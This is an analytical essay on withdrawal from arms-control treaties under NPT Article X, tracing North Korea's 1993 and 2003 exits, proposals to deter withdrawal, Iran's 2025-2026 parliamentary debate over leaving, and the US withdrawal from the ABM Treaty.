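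In May 1994 North Korea began removing spent fuel from its reactor without IAEA inspectors present, although the agency had said it needed them there to reconstruct the reactor's history. The United States considered an attack. Carter's visit eased the crisis, and in October the United States and North Korea concluded the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and its reprocessing plant, where it could separate plutonium from spent fuel, and the IAEA monitored the freeze. In return, an American-led consortium would build two reactors less suited to making weapons material and deliver 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. North Korea also agreed to remain a party to the treaty, as Du Preez and Potter (2003) note in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, and this promise became important later.

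The freeze held for eight years, during which North Korea produced no plutonium. But the IAEA never finished checking the original inventory, and the reactors fell far behind schedule.

### The withdrawal of January 2003

In October 2002, American diplomats visiting Pyongyang accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. Kerr's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* gives two accounts of the response. American officials reported that the North Koreans had admitted it. North Korea called this a fabrication and said it had claimed only a right to possess nuclear weapons if the United States broke their agreement. By 2010, North Korea was announcing that it was developing an enrichment program.

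The consortium suspended oil deliveries in November. On December 12 North Korea announced that it would restart its frozen facilities. Between December 22 and 24 it cut the IAEA's seals and disrupted the agency's cameras. It ordered the inspectors out on December 27, and they left on December 31.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on January 10, 2003. In its government statement, which appears in KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), it declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal and declared itself free of the safeguards agreement. It said that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and made it a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack, that the United States had cut off its oil, and that the IAEA was serving American policy. It added that it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons.

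North Korea's UN ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, gave January 11 as the effective date of the withdrawal. At a press conference summarized in the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003), he warned that his government would regard sanctions as a declaration of war. The Security Council's president received North Korea's letter that morning and circulated it to members, according to UN News' *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal from nuclear arms accord* (2003).

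Bunn and Rhinelander place the inspectors' expulsion after the announcement, but Kerr's dates show that it came first. The order matters because a notice period protects the other parties most when inspectors can keep watch until it ends, and in this case the inspectors had already gone.

### Could North Korea resume the old notice?

North Korea argued that it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993 and needed to serve only the last day. Article X does not forbid this, and the United States had agreed to a statement that described the withdrawal as suspended. According to North Korea, an American diplomat also told its negotiators in December 1993 that the United States understood North Korea's unique status. KCNA added that the Agreed Framework had further recognized that status by postponing full safeguards until the new reactors were well advanced.

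North Korea's argument that it had only one day of notice left to serve fails mainly because it defeats the purpose of the notice, which is to give other governments three months to respond to a state's current reasons and conduct. If a state could serve all but the last day and then stop, it could withdraw on one day's notice at any later time. The United States could not grant North Korea that right on behalf of the treaty's other members. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect but does not provide for pausing one. Even if a pause were possible, North Korea's 1994 promise to remain a party is hard to reconcile with a withdrawal still in progress.

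North Korea also relied on the notice period from 1993 while giving new reasons for withdrawing. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that if it was resuming the 1993 notice, it had to rely on the reasons it gave then, and that if it wanted to rely on events under President Bush, it had to give new notice and wait another three months.

Most governments treated the announcement as a new notice of withdrawal. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that day that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months, according to the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*. Du Preez and Potter describe April 10 as the generally accepted date for the withdrawal to take effect, although neither the depositaries nor any other party had formally said so.

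Kirgis tentatively read the three-month notice requirement as a promise rather than a condition of withdrawal. A state that broke it might still have left the treaty at once, but would owe reparation to anyone harmed by the missing notice. This reading is possible, but it would make the notice period nearly worthless because states had no obvious court in which to claim reparation. A more sensible reading treats a late notice as valid and counts the three months from the day the state gave it.

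The date mattered because American officials reported that North Korea restarted its reactor in late February. If its withdrawal took effect only in April, North Korea was still bound by the NPT and its safeguards agreement, and running the reactor without inspectors violated that agreement. ElBaradei took this view in March.

### Did the reasons qualify?

Bunn and Timerbaev reject both reasons that North Korea gave in 1993. They point out that Team Spirit was one of many American exercises in South Korea, that it involved no nuclear weapons, and that the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from the country two years earlier. They also doubt that the inspectors' alleged bias was related to the treaty's subject.

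They are right that neither event justified leaving, but they interpret the treaty's subject too narrowly. The IAEA uses inspections to verify that members are keeping their central promise, so genuinely biased inspections would surely relate to the treaty's subject. Nuclear threats do too, and the depositaries had answered North Korea by pointing to their nuclear assurances. The 1993 reasons were weak because the events were hardly extraordinary. Team Spirit was a familiar exercise, and the inspectors were following up evidence that North Korea's own inventory was wrong.

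North Korea had better reasons for withdrawing in 2003 than in 1993. Kerr notes that the Bush administration had published a report that emphasized pre-emptive attack and named North Korea. A leaked review of American nuclear policy had listed the country among those against which the United States should be prepared to use nuclear weapons, although it did not mention pre-emptive nuclear strikes. The Agreed Framework had obliged the United States to give North Korea formal assurances against the use of nuclear weapons. The North Korean government could honestly have believed that its survival was in danger, even though the United States denied any intention to attack.

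Someone reviewing whether North Korea acted in good faith would still have had questions. A reporter asked Pak why North Korea needed to leave the NPT if its program was peaceful, and he answered only that American threats had led to the withdrawal. In February 2005 North Korea announced that it had nuclear weapons. That makes its earlier denial look false, or at least short-lived, but it does not disprove its fear of attack, which if anything is a reason to want a bomb. Article X requires a state to describe the events that endanger it, but not to say what it plans to do after it leaves, which is what North Korea's neighbors most needed to know.

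Kirgis doubted that anyone could test North Korea's reasons for withdrawing, as he had with the similar clause in the ABM Treaty. Ahlström found none of North Korea's arguments persuasive. Both positions can be right, because a state may have the power to judge whether its reasons justify withdrawal and still judge badly.

### Could a state leave while breaking the treaty?

Ford points out in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that both of North Korea's moves to withdraw followed accusations of cheating. It gave notice in 1993 after the IAEA found undeclared plutonium work, and it completed its exit in 2003 after American officials confronted it over enrichment. If a violator can leave as soon as it is caught, the treaty binds only members that do not intend to cheat.

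Article X does not require a withdrawing state to be in compliance with the treaty. A state cannot end a treaty by citing a change of circumstances that its own breach caused, but this rule does not cover withdrawal under a treaty's own clause. The duty of good faith might still prevent a state in breach from withdrawing. In 2004, Germany asked the NPT's members to agree that such a state could not withdraw, which suggests that not everyone thought this was already the rule. It is more likely that North Korea could leave but remained responsible for what it had done as a member.

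North Korea remained liable for its earlier violations after it left the NPT, but this liability was difficult to enforce. Kirgis quotes Article 26 of North Korea's safeguards agreement, which kept the agreement in force only while the country was a party to the treaty. Once the withdrawal took effect, inspectors lost their legal right to return and gather evidence, the main means of proving those violations.

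### What North Korea kept

When North Korea left the treaty, it had a small working reactor, a reprocessing plant and about 8,000 spent fuel rods. A group of former American officials estimated in March 2003 that the rods contained enough plutonium for five or six weapons. They warned that North Korea was apparently moving the rods out of reach of inspectors and air strikes.

Little of North Korea's nuclear capacity came from cooperation under the NPT. The Soviet Union had supplied a research reactor and trained North Korean scientists before the country joined the treaty. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, the reactor that produced the fuel rods was a copy of a British one whose design was public, and its uranium probably came mostly from North Korean mines. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) concludes that a duty to return foreign supplies would do little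 to stop a country with so much capacity of its own. Such a duty also could not have removed the knowledge its scientists had gained.

By withdrawing, North Korea gave up its chance of getting the two promised reactors and the oil, but by January 2003 these gave it little reason to stay in the treaty. The consortium had suspended the oil two months before the withdrawal, and the reactor site was still at an early stage of construction.

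### The Security Council in the spring of 2003

Governments that considered the withdrawal effective from April 10 still had three months to respond. On February 12 the IAEA's board voted 31 to 0, with Russia and Cuba abstaining, to report North Korea to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement. A week later the Council referred the report to a group of experts from its member states. Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) quotes a diplomat as saying that the Council was passing on the ball "because we've never seen a ball like this before".

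The United States then sought a public statement criticizing North Korea. China and Russia blocked it on April 8, and the Council met behind closed doors the next day. Its president told reporters that the members were concerned and would follow developments. The Council adopted no resolution and did not order North Korea to stay in the treaty, readmit inspectors or leave the fuel rods alone.

China and Russia argued that pressure would spoil the chance of talks. North Korea had threatened war over sanctions, and the United States, which had just invaded Iraq, did not press for them. Du Preez and Potter add that Pakistan, then a Council member, had never joined the NPT and was suspected of helping North Korea with enrichment. On April 6, North Korea's Foreign Ministry said Iraq showed that only a "tremendous military deterrent force" could prevent an attack.

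North Korea's attempt to shorten the notice period had little to do with the Council's failure. The Council's members knew of the withdrawal on January 10, had the IAEA's report in February and met the day before what most governments accepted as its effective date. When North Korea gave notice in 1993, the United States used the notice period to negotiate with it directly. In early 2003 the United States insisted on involving other countries, but North Korea would deal only with the United States. China hosted talks from April, too late to affect the withdrawal.

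The treaty has a slightly better record of exposing cheating. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the IAEA did its job by finding credible evidence of violations, which made diplomacy and UN action possible. This is fair for the plutonium discovered in 1992. But the United States, not the inspectors, revealed the enrichment program, and after December 2002 the IAEA could do little more than study satellite pictures of the reactor.

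### A member or not?

NPT members have avoided deciding whether North Korea left the treaty. At their 2005 review conference, the chair set North Korea's nameplate aside. In 2010, the UN still listed the country among the parties, with a note that its status was uncertain.

The International Peace Institute gives several reasons for this reluctance. If no one recognized the exit, North Korea could return without having set an official precedent. If the other members recognized it and did nothing, they would seem to accept that a state could prepare a weapons program inside the treaty and then leave. If they recognized it and punished North Korea, they would need a legal basis for penalizing a state for using a right that Article X grants. Recognition would also have required them to acknowledge a new kind of nuclear-armed state, one that had earlier promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

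Agreement would have been hard to reach anyway. At a February 2003 summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, the movement's NPT members "noted the withdrawal". North Korea's delegates had reportedly persuaded the summit to drop a call to reverse it. China and Russia opposed formal discussion among the treaty's parties.

The ambiguity over North Korea's NPT membership made it possible for the country to return, but also let it ask for something in exchange. In September 2005 it promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the treaty as part of a deal that included a discussion of new reactors, even though the other governments had never agreed that its membership had ended.

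### After the first nuclear test

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and this time the Security Council acted within days. Resolution 1718 imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty. The demand for a retraction implies that North Korea may still have been a party, but the demand for a return implies that it had presumably left.

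Using its Charter powers, the Security Council ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and to act in accordance with the obligations that apply to NPT parties and the terms of its safeguards agreement. North Korea therefore owed those duties under the Charter whether or not it was still a party to the NPT, so the Council avoided having to decide that question. After North Korea's second nuclear test in May 2009, the Council adopted Resolution 1874, which repeated these demands and added further sanctions.

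The Council could have given such an order in April 2003, because its authority did not depend on a nuclear test. The credible prospect of an order might have changed North Korea's calculations before it separated more plutonium, though a government that believed it was the next target after Iraq might well have gone ahead anyway. Ahlström, writing before the test, found that the withdrawal had brought North Korea no negative consequences, and the heavy penalties came only after the test.

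Sanctions and renewed talks produced a partial reversal. In 2007 North Korea shut down its reactor and let IAEA inspectors return to verify the closure. The arrangement collapsed in 2009, when North Korea expelled the inspectors again and resumed reprocessing.

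## Proposals to tighten Article X, and Iran's threat to use it

North Korea built up its nuclear capacity while it was a party to the NPT, then withdrew and kept that capacity. Over the next few years, governments and outside experts proposed ways to make such a withdrawal harder or less useful. Most proposals left the text of Article X unchanged and relied on the Security Council, export contracts and general treaty law.

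### A guaranteed hearing in the Security Council

ElBaradei suggested that a notice of withdrawal "should prompt an automatic review" by the Security Council. In 2005 Bunn and Rhinelander suggested that the Council announce in advance that it would examine every withdrawal and ask whether the state was leaving to make nuclear weapons. If it found a threat to the peace, it could delay the withdrawal, attach conditions or forbid it. It could also act after the three-month notice period ended.

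A panel of former ministers and presidents, appointed by the UN secretary-general, also wanted a withdrawal notice to lead immediately to inspections to check whether the state had kept the treaty, on the Security Council's orders if necessary. North Korea had expelled inspectors before it announced its withdrawal, so the Council had little fresh evidence during the notice period. An inspection order would at least have forced North Korea to refuse openly.

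Automatic review guarantees that the Council will discuss a withdrawal, but any permanent member can still veto a decision. As a partial solution, nuclear experts convened by Stanford and Princeton universities wanted the Council to declare in advance that leaving the treaty to make weapons is a threat to the peace, and to be ready to authorize escalating measures. Governments would then agree on the principle before they knew whose ally it would hurt. A permanent member could still veto the measures, but it would be going back on its own declaration.

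The Council moved partway toward these proposals in Resolution 1887, which it adopted unanimously in September 2009. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", including the events that the departing state describes, but did not commit to any outcome. No state has given notice since, so the undertaking remains untested.

### Duties that outlast membership

France argued in 2004 that a state should stay responsible after withdrawal for violations it committed as a member, and Security Council Resolution 1887 affirmed this. The resolution added little law, because Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already preserves such responsibility, but it spares the Council an argument about the principle during a crisis.

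Germany proposed in the same year that nuclear equipment, technology and know-how acquired through NPT membership should remain under IAEA safeguards forever. The usual NPT safeguards agreement ends when membership ends, so permanent safeguards need another legal basis. A supplier can provide one in its export terms. For example, Country A might sell Country B a reactor only if B agrees that inspectors may keep checking the reactor and its fuel even if B leaves the NPT. Resolution 1887 urged suppliers to require this condition.

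Such terms cannot cover what B builds for itself, and inspectors cannot measure know-how. The Stanford and Princeton group therefore wanted safeguards to continue on everything nuclear that a state possessed on the day it withdrew, including plants it had built itself. That would have covered North Korea's reactor. But a state that had never agreed to such inspections would have to accept them only if the Council ordered them.

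France also proposed that a departing state return the nuclear supplies it had received as a member. Resolution 1887 encouraged suppliers to reserve a right to ask for them back, along with any weapons-usable material made with them. This would be difficult to carry out, because a reactor that has run for years is too radioactive to ship back, and a government that has left to build a bomb is unlikely to let the supplier's engineers in. The clause is more useful as a deterrent, since a country that depends on foreign fuel and spare parts would know that it could lose both by leaving.

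That deterrent would apply to Iran's power reactor at Bushehr but not to its enrichment plants, which matter much more for building a bomb. Russia built the reactor and supplies its fuel, so a return clause would put some of Iran's electricity at risk. The enrichment plants developed from centrifuge designs that Iran bought on the black market run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, so no supplier has a contract under which it could reclaim them.

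### Who objected, and why

Germany made the most ambitious proposal, asking members to agree that a state in breach of the treaty could not withdraw. Bunn and Rhinelander hoped that the 2005 review conference would endorse it. NPT members hold these conferences every five years and decide by consensus, so one government can block a text. The 2005 conference ended without agreement on substance.

The United States had pressed for action against North Korea, yet Bunn and Timerbaev report that at the 2005 conference it described withdrawal as a "sovereign right", apparently available for any reason. They thought this contradicted the position it had taken when negotiating the treaty. In a 2007 working paper on deterring and responding to withdrawal by violators, the United States conceded that the NPT "conveys no power to stop withdrawal" when other governments find the reasons frivolous or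 improper.

Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, including Iran, also treated Article X as a sovereign right, but they went further. They argued that a review conference could not narrow the right by reinterpreting it, because that would amend the treaty without following the amendment procedure. They also resented being asked for new commitments when the five recognized nuclear powers, which hold vetoes in the UN Security Council that would judge a withdrawal, had not disarmed.

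Amending Article X is close to impossible. Under Article VIII of the NPT, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's board. Even then it binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that wanted to keep an easy exit could decline to ratify.

The objection holds for the German ban, which would add a condition that Article X does not contain. It is much weaker against the other proposals. A state that buys a reactor owes lasting safeguards because it accepted them when it made the purchase, and a state must obey a Security Council order because it joined the United Nations. Neither duty stops a state from leaving the NPT. They reduce what it gains by leaving, but Article X does not guarantee those gains.

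### The 2026 review conference

According to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the most recent review conference ended in New York on May 22, 2026 without an outcome document, the third in a row to fail. It therefore decided nothing about withdrawal, though the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2026), a working paper from eleven mostly European countries, had listed "discouraging withdrawal" among its topics.

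A dispute over Iran did the most to block the final draft. The United States insisted on stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and complained that the draft no longer mentioned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, adds that other disagreements could also have blocked the draft, and that by the last day few of the treaty's usual supporters were enthusiastic about the draft.

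The word "never" has some bearing on Article X because the NPT forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons only while Iran is a party, and a permanent ban goes further. A conference document could not have imposed such a ban, but if Iran had accepted the sentence and later withdrawn from the treaty, other governments would have cited it against Iran.

The treatment of the attacks also matters because Iran would cite them in a notice of withdrawal. The first draft noted "grave concerns" about attacks on Iranian facilities. The next draft, which the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* describes, replaced this with a general paragraph that named no country. Several delegations nonetheless said the bombing was contrary to the NPT's principles and to international law.

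### From the first attacks to the withdrawal bills

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on June 22 the United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Both countries bombed safeguarded Iranian sites again in 2026. Israel has never joined the NPT, while the United States is one of the treaty's three depositaries.

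On September 20, 2026, the Iranian lawmaker Hossein Ali Haji Deligani sent parliament's presiding board a proposal, under the most urgent procedure, to leave the treaty. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported the bill in *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Haji Deligani argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran nothing but harm, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026).

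Vetogate also quoted Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, who said that Iran would not withdraw because higher officials had instructed against it. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. He warned that even debating withdrawal could be harmful, and that announcing it might alienate China and Russia.

Parliament did not drop the bill after this rebuff. By September 29 the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, had said that parliament would examine the plan, according to *Парламент Ирана может рассмотреть план выхода из ДНЯО* (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. In early November the foreign ministry said that Iran still adhered to the treaty and would observe all its provisions. On November 15 a senior lawmaker, Qashqavi, called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal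 a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

Ebrahim Azizi, chairman of the national security committee, said on November 23 that withdrawal was a matter for the state's leadership and that once it decided, parliament would pass urgent bills to give officials legal cover. Lawmakers had already drafted and registered the bills, according to Парламентская газета's *Fars* (2026), which relays his remarks from an Iranian news agency. As of November 23, Iran had not given notice under Article X.

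### Would Iran's reasons qualify?

Iran could meet the conditions of Article X far more easily than North Korea could. In 1993, North Korea complained of a familiar military exercise and of inspectors who were following up evidence of cheating. Iran could point out that two nuclear-armed states bombed facilities that the IAEA was supposed to be safeguarding. The bombing was plainly extraordinary, and it concerns the treaty's subject because the targets were nuclear sites and the stated purpose was to stop Iran from getting a bomb. A government at war on its own territory can also honestly say that its supreme interests are in danger.

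Article X does not require a departing state to be blameless, so Iran would keep its right to withdraw even if it helped to bring the attacks on itself by enriching uranium far beyond the needs of its power reactor and obstructing inspectors. Nor does a safeguards violation entitle other states to bomb the violator; the IAEA's statute provides for a report to the Security Council.

Iran's case also exposes a flaw in the German proposal. The ban was meant to stop cheats from escaping the treaty, but it would also have kept Iran in when it had an honest reason to leave. If members had adopted it, then on June 12, 2025, one day before the bombing began, Iran would have lost its right to withdraw. It could have recovered the right by returning to compliance, but the IAEA's board would have decided when it had complied, and inspectors would have had to verify material at sites that were under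 attack or in ruins.

In *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (2012), written long before the attacks, Joyner argued that an Iranian withdrawal would be lawful. He relies mainly on the text of Article X, which gives a "right" to "each Party". The words "if it decides" come before all the conditions, so the departing state judges every one of them. Its statement of reasons need only list the events that it "regards" as dangerous. The remaining limit is good faith, which Joyner takes to mean sincerity and the absence of pretext.

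He also reads the notice requirements, as Kirgis tentatively did, as duties, not conditions for leaving. He follows the law professor Masahiko Asada, who compares them to the duty to report acts of self-defense to the Security Council. States often neglect that duty, but their actions still count as self-defense. The comparison is weak, because states report self-defense after they act, while the NPT notice is meant to give others time before a withdrawal takes effect.

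In 2012 Iran's grievances were sanctions, the denial of what it saw as its right to enrich uranium, cyberattacks, the killing of its scientists and alleged spying through the IAEA. Joyner thought these were enough to justify withdrawal under Article X. Someone who doubted that then could reasonably accept the bombing of Iran in 2025 and 2026 as sufficient.

Bunn and Timerbaev take the opposing view, that outsiders may judge a state's reasons for leaving. This argument is now much weaker against Iran, because its reasons would probably be judged sufficient. A better argument is that Iran would be acting in bad faith if it did what Ardestani recommended and built a weapon before leaving. It would violate the treaty's central promise while still a member, and a later notice citing the attacks would look like a pretext. But Ardestani is one lawmaker and was giving his own opinion.

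The Security Council can use the Charter to impose the NPT's duties on a state that leaves the treaty, as it did with North Korea in 2006. Joyner goes too far when he says that the Council may criticize a state's decision to withdraw but may not overrule it, though he may be right about membership in the treaty itself. The Council may already have imposed such duties on Iran. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered a 30-day process to restore older Council resolutions that order Iran to stop enriching uranium, and the 30 days ended in late September. If those resolutions are in force, which Iran, Russia and China deny, leaving the NPT would not free Iran to enrich.

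A new order would be hard to obtain because Russia or China could veto it. The United States could vote on it despite having carried out some of the attacks, because the Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain does not apply to enforcement measures. In this case, automatic review would let a state with a large stake in the outcome help decide it. Iran could dismiss an adverse decision on that ground, and many other governments might sympathize.

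### A threat that works without being carried out

Iran has hinted at withdrawal for more than twenty years. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, its negotiators sometimes suggested to European governments that Iran would follow North Korea if pressed too hard. In January 2020 the foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that Iran would leave if the Europeans took its nuclear program to the Security Council.

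The threat gives Iran leverage because its exit would hurt other governments' interests. Inspectors would lose their legal right to enter, Iran's neighbors would have to plan for the possibility of an Iranian bomb, and some might want their own. Iran can offer to stay in exchange for sanctions relief or a promise of no further attacks, but it would lose this leverage once it left.

Azizi's account of the procedure suits this purpose well. Registered bills make Iran look ready to leave quickly, the leadership keeps the decision to itself, and the foreign ministry's assurances preserve the benefits of membership. Nobody need have planned it this way. Ardestani and Haji Deligani seem to disagree sincerely, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate within Iran's society and its centers of power. A real disagreement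 gives Iran much the same leverage as a planned one, perhaps more, because foreign governments cannot be sure which side will win.

Iran's leverage appears modest. The threat to withdraw did not prevent two bombing campaigns or the return of UN sanctions in September 2025, and Iran did not carry out Zarif's threat when the sanctions came back. Each time Iran stays in the treaty after such an event, its next warning is less believable. The threat also weakens as Iran restricts inspections while remaining in the treaty, because the other parties would then lose less if it left. Парламентская газета links to a report that the IAEA was concerned about its lack of access to an Iranian nuclear site.

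Ardestani's worry about China and Russia is one reason an actual withdrawal is unattractive, since Iran relies on both for trade and for their votes in the Security Council. Iran would also have to give three months' notice, and the United States or Israel might treat the notice as a reason to attack before the withdrawal took effect. Euronews reported in November 2026 that the result of the American midterm elections appeared to have made a new full-scale attack less likely for the time being, but a notice of withdrawal could quickly reverse that.

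The notice period therefore burdens a state that honestly fears attack as well as one that plans to cheat. It may push a frightened government toward the order Ardestani favored, building the bomb first and giving notice afterward. Safeguards that continued after withdrawal would reduce this danger. Iran could leave without immediately alarming its enemies, and it would gain much less by threatening to leave. But no supplier's contract covers Iran's own enrichment plants, so continuing safeguards there would require either Iran's consent or an order from the Council.

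## The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1993 the United States publicly questioned whether North Korea's reasons for leaving the NPT were extraordinary events. Eight years later it invoked a clause nearly identical to the NPT's to leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It gave notice on December 13, 2001, and left on June 13, 2002, after the required six months. Russia called the decision a mistake but accepted that the United States had a right to leave.

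### What the treaty limited

An ABM system uses radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming nuclear warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory with such systems. Boese (2002) explains in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* that they expected that if either built a shield, the other would add missiles to overcome it. If one side could shoot down 500 warheads, the other could restore its threat by deploying 500 more, and both would have spent a great deal without changing the balance between them. Without a shield, each side also knew that a first strike would bring devastating retaliation.

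The treaty originally let each side protect two areas, its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The Soviet Union chose Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota but dismantled its system within a few months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002). Neither side could develop, test or deploy ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

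Article XV gave the treaty unlimited duration but included the standard supreme-interest clause. A withdrawing party had to give the other party six months' notice and state the extraordinary events that it believed had jeopardized its supreme interests.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the parties could also amend the treaty instead of withdrawing, and a joint commission had to consider changes in the strategic situation that affected the treaty's provisions. The parties could raise concerns in the commission, but it could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017).

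### The decision to leave

George W. Bush campaigned for missile defense, and in September 2000 he promised to offer Russia amendments to the treaty that would permit it. *U.S. Withdrawal from the Antiballistic Missile Treaty* (Rusten, 2010) describes the speech of May 1, 2001, in which Bush made missile defense a priority, less than four months after taking office. His plans would very likely require leaving the treaty.

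Kirgis thought Bush was preparing to argue a fundamental change of circumstances, because Bush stressed in the speech how much the world had changed since 1972. That argument would have had to meet the five strict conditions in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. By August, John Bolton, the undersecretary of state for arms control, was indicating that the United States might instead use Article XV, which let it judge for itself whether it had grounds to withdraw.

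The administration spent most of 2001 trying to persuade Russia to leave the treaty jointly. Boese reports in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* that Putin said Russia had been ready to modify the treaty but the Americans would discuss only ways of ending it. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld largely confirmed this, though he said the United States had made a number of proposals. On November 29 the UN General Assembly voted 82 to 5, with 62 abstentions, for a resolution supporting the treaty. Two weeks later the United States gave notice of withdrawal to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, the former Soviet republics that had inherited nuclear weapons.

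### The reasons in the note and in the speech

The State Department described the extraordinary events in one paragraph of its diplomatic note, which appears in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*. It wrote that since 1972 a number of states and other groups had acquired weapons of mass destruction or were seeking them. It said some were prepared to use these weapons against the United States, as had "recently been demonstrated", an apparent reference to the September 11 attacks. Several states were also developing long-range missiles. The United States had therefore concluded that it must develop, test and deploy missile defenses.

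Bush gave a more direct reason that morning, saying in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Bush, 2001) that the treaty "hinders our Government's ability to develop ways to protect our people".

The two statements are consistent, since the note described a danger and Bush described the treaty as an obstacle to countering it. But only the danger could satisfy Article XV. Every arms treaty restricts its parties, so if that restriction counted as an extraordinary event, a state could withdraw whenever it wanted to do what it had promised not to do.

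### Extraordinary events or a new policy?

The United States arguably met the test in Article XV. In 1972 the Soviet Union was the main missile threat to the United States. By 2001 several hostile governments were working on longer-range missiles, and in August 1998 North Korea had fired a multistage rocket over Japan. The attacks of September 11 suggested that the threat of retaliation would not deter some enemies. A missile defense takes years to build, so a government that waited until a hostile missile was ready would be too late. Article XV does not require the extraordinary events that justify withdrawal to be sudden.

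Putin called the American reasons unconvincing. He told the *Financial Times* that terrorists and rogue states did not have strategic ballistic missiles and were unlikely ever to have them. He was wrong about North Korea, which tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017.

The argument against the withdrawal is that most of the stated events were trends that had developed over 29 years. The only recent event, the September 11 attacks, involved hijacked airliners rather than missiles, so it had little connection with the treaty's subject. The State Department did not mention the 1998 launch, which would have been a much better example. Joseph Biden, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, doubted that the threats the administration often cited jeopardized the country's supreme interests. He and Senator Carl Levin pointed out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a long-range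 missile attack the least likely threat.

The administration had also chosen its policy before September 11, and some of its supporters had wanted to leave the treaty for much longer. In the Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, a speaker recalled that people "frankly thought we were out of our minds" for believing withdrawal was possible. The attacks therefore did not cause the decision, but the stated fear may still have been sincere, because Bush had already spoken in May about missiles in the hands of irresponsible states.

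Critics also argued that the treaty was not yet obstructing work on missile defense. At a press conference transcribed in the Arms Control Association's *ABM Treaty Withdrawal*, the physicist Lisbeth Gronlund said that the ground-based system, which was due to receive $3.2 billion in the coming year, could be fully tested under the treaty. The treaty would eventually obstruct three other programs, she said, but these were to receive $15 million, $50 million and $175 million and were years away from a test that it prohibited.

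John Rhinelander, a former legal adviser to the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought the United States could easily stay in it. In his view, a one-sentence notice to Russia could make the planned American test site in Alaska lawful, and an amendment could suspend for ten years the ban on testing air-based and sea-based systems.

These proposals addressed the administration's complaint about testing better than its wish to deploy a defense. The Pentagon wanted the Alaskan silos to provide an emergency defense by 2004, and Gronlund acknowledged that the treaty prohibited deployment there. An amendment permitting a defense of the whole country would have removed the treaty's central promise. Bush was therefore right that the treaty blocked his policy, but that policy was not one of the "extraordinary events" that the withdrawal clause required.

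The American statement would probably have passed a good-faith review and failed a stricter one. The danger was plausible, and the administration seems to have believed in it. But the gradual spread of missiles was the kind of strategic change that the treaty's negotiators had left to the commission and to amendment. According to Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, the administration had refused to offer or consider any amendments. In effect, it treated Article XV as an unconditional right to leave on six months' notice with a brief statement of reasons.

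### Why nobody contested it

The ABM Treaty did not designate anyone to judge a withdrawal, and no court had obvious jurisdiction. Other governments could complain, but only Russia had a clear legal interest in the treaty. Earlier in 2001, David Sloss had pointed out that a state leaving the NPT must explain itself to every party and to the Security Council, while a state leaving the ABM Treaty had to explain itself only to the other party. That is a good reason to treat the two withdrawals differently in procedure, but it does not answer André de Hoogh's question of why the most powerful state in the world should be able to claim extraordinary events when a small state had met with protests for doing so.

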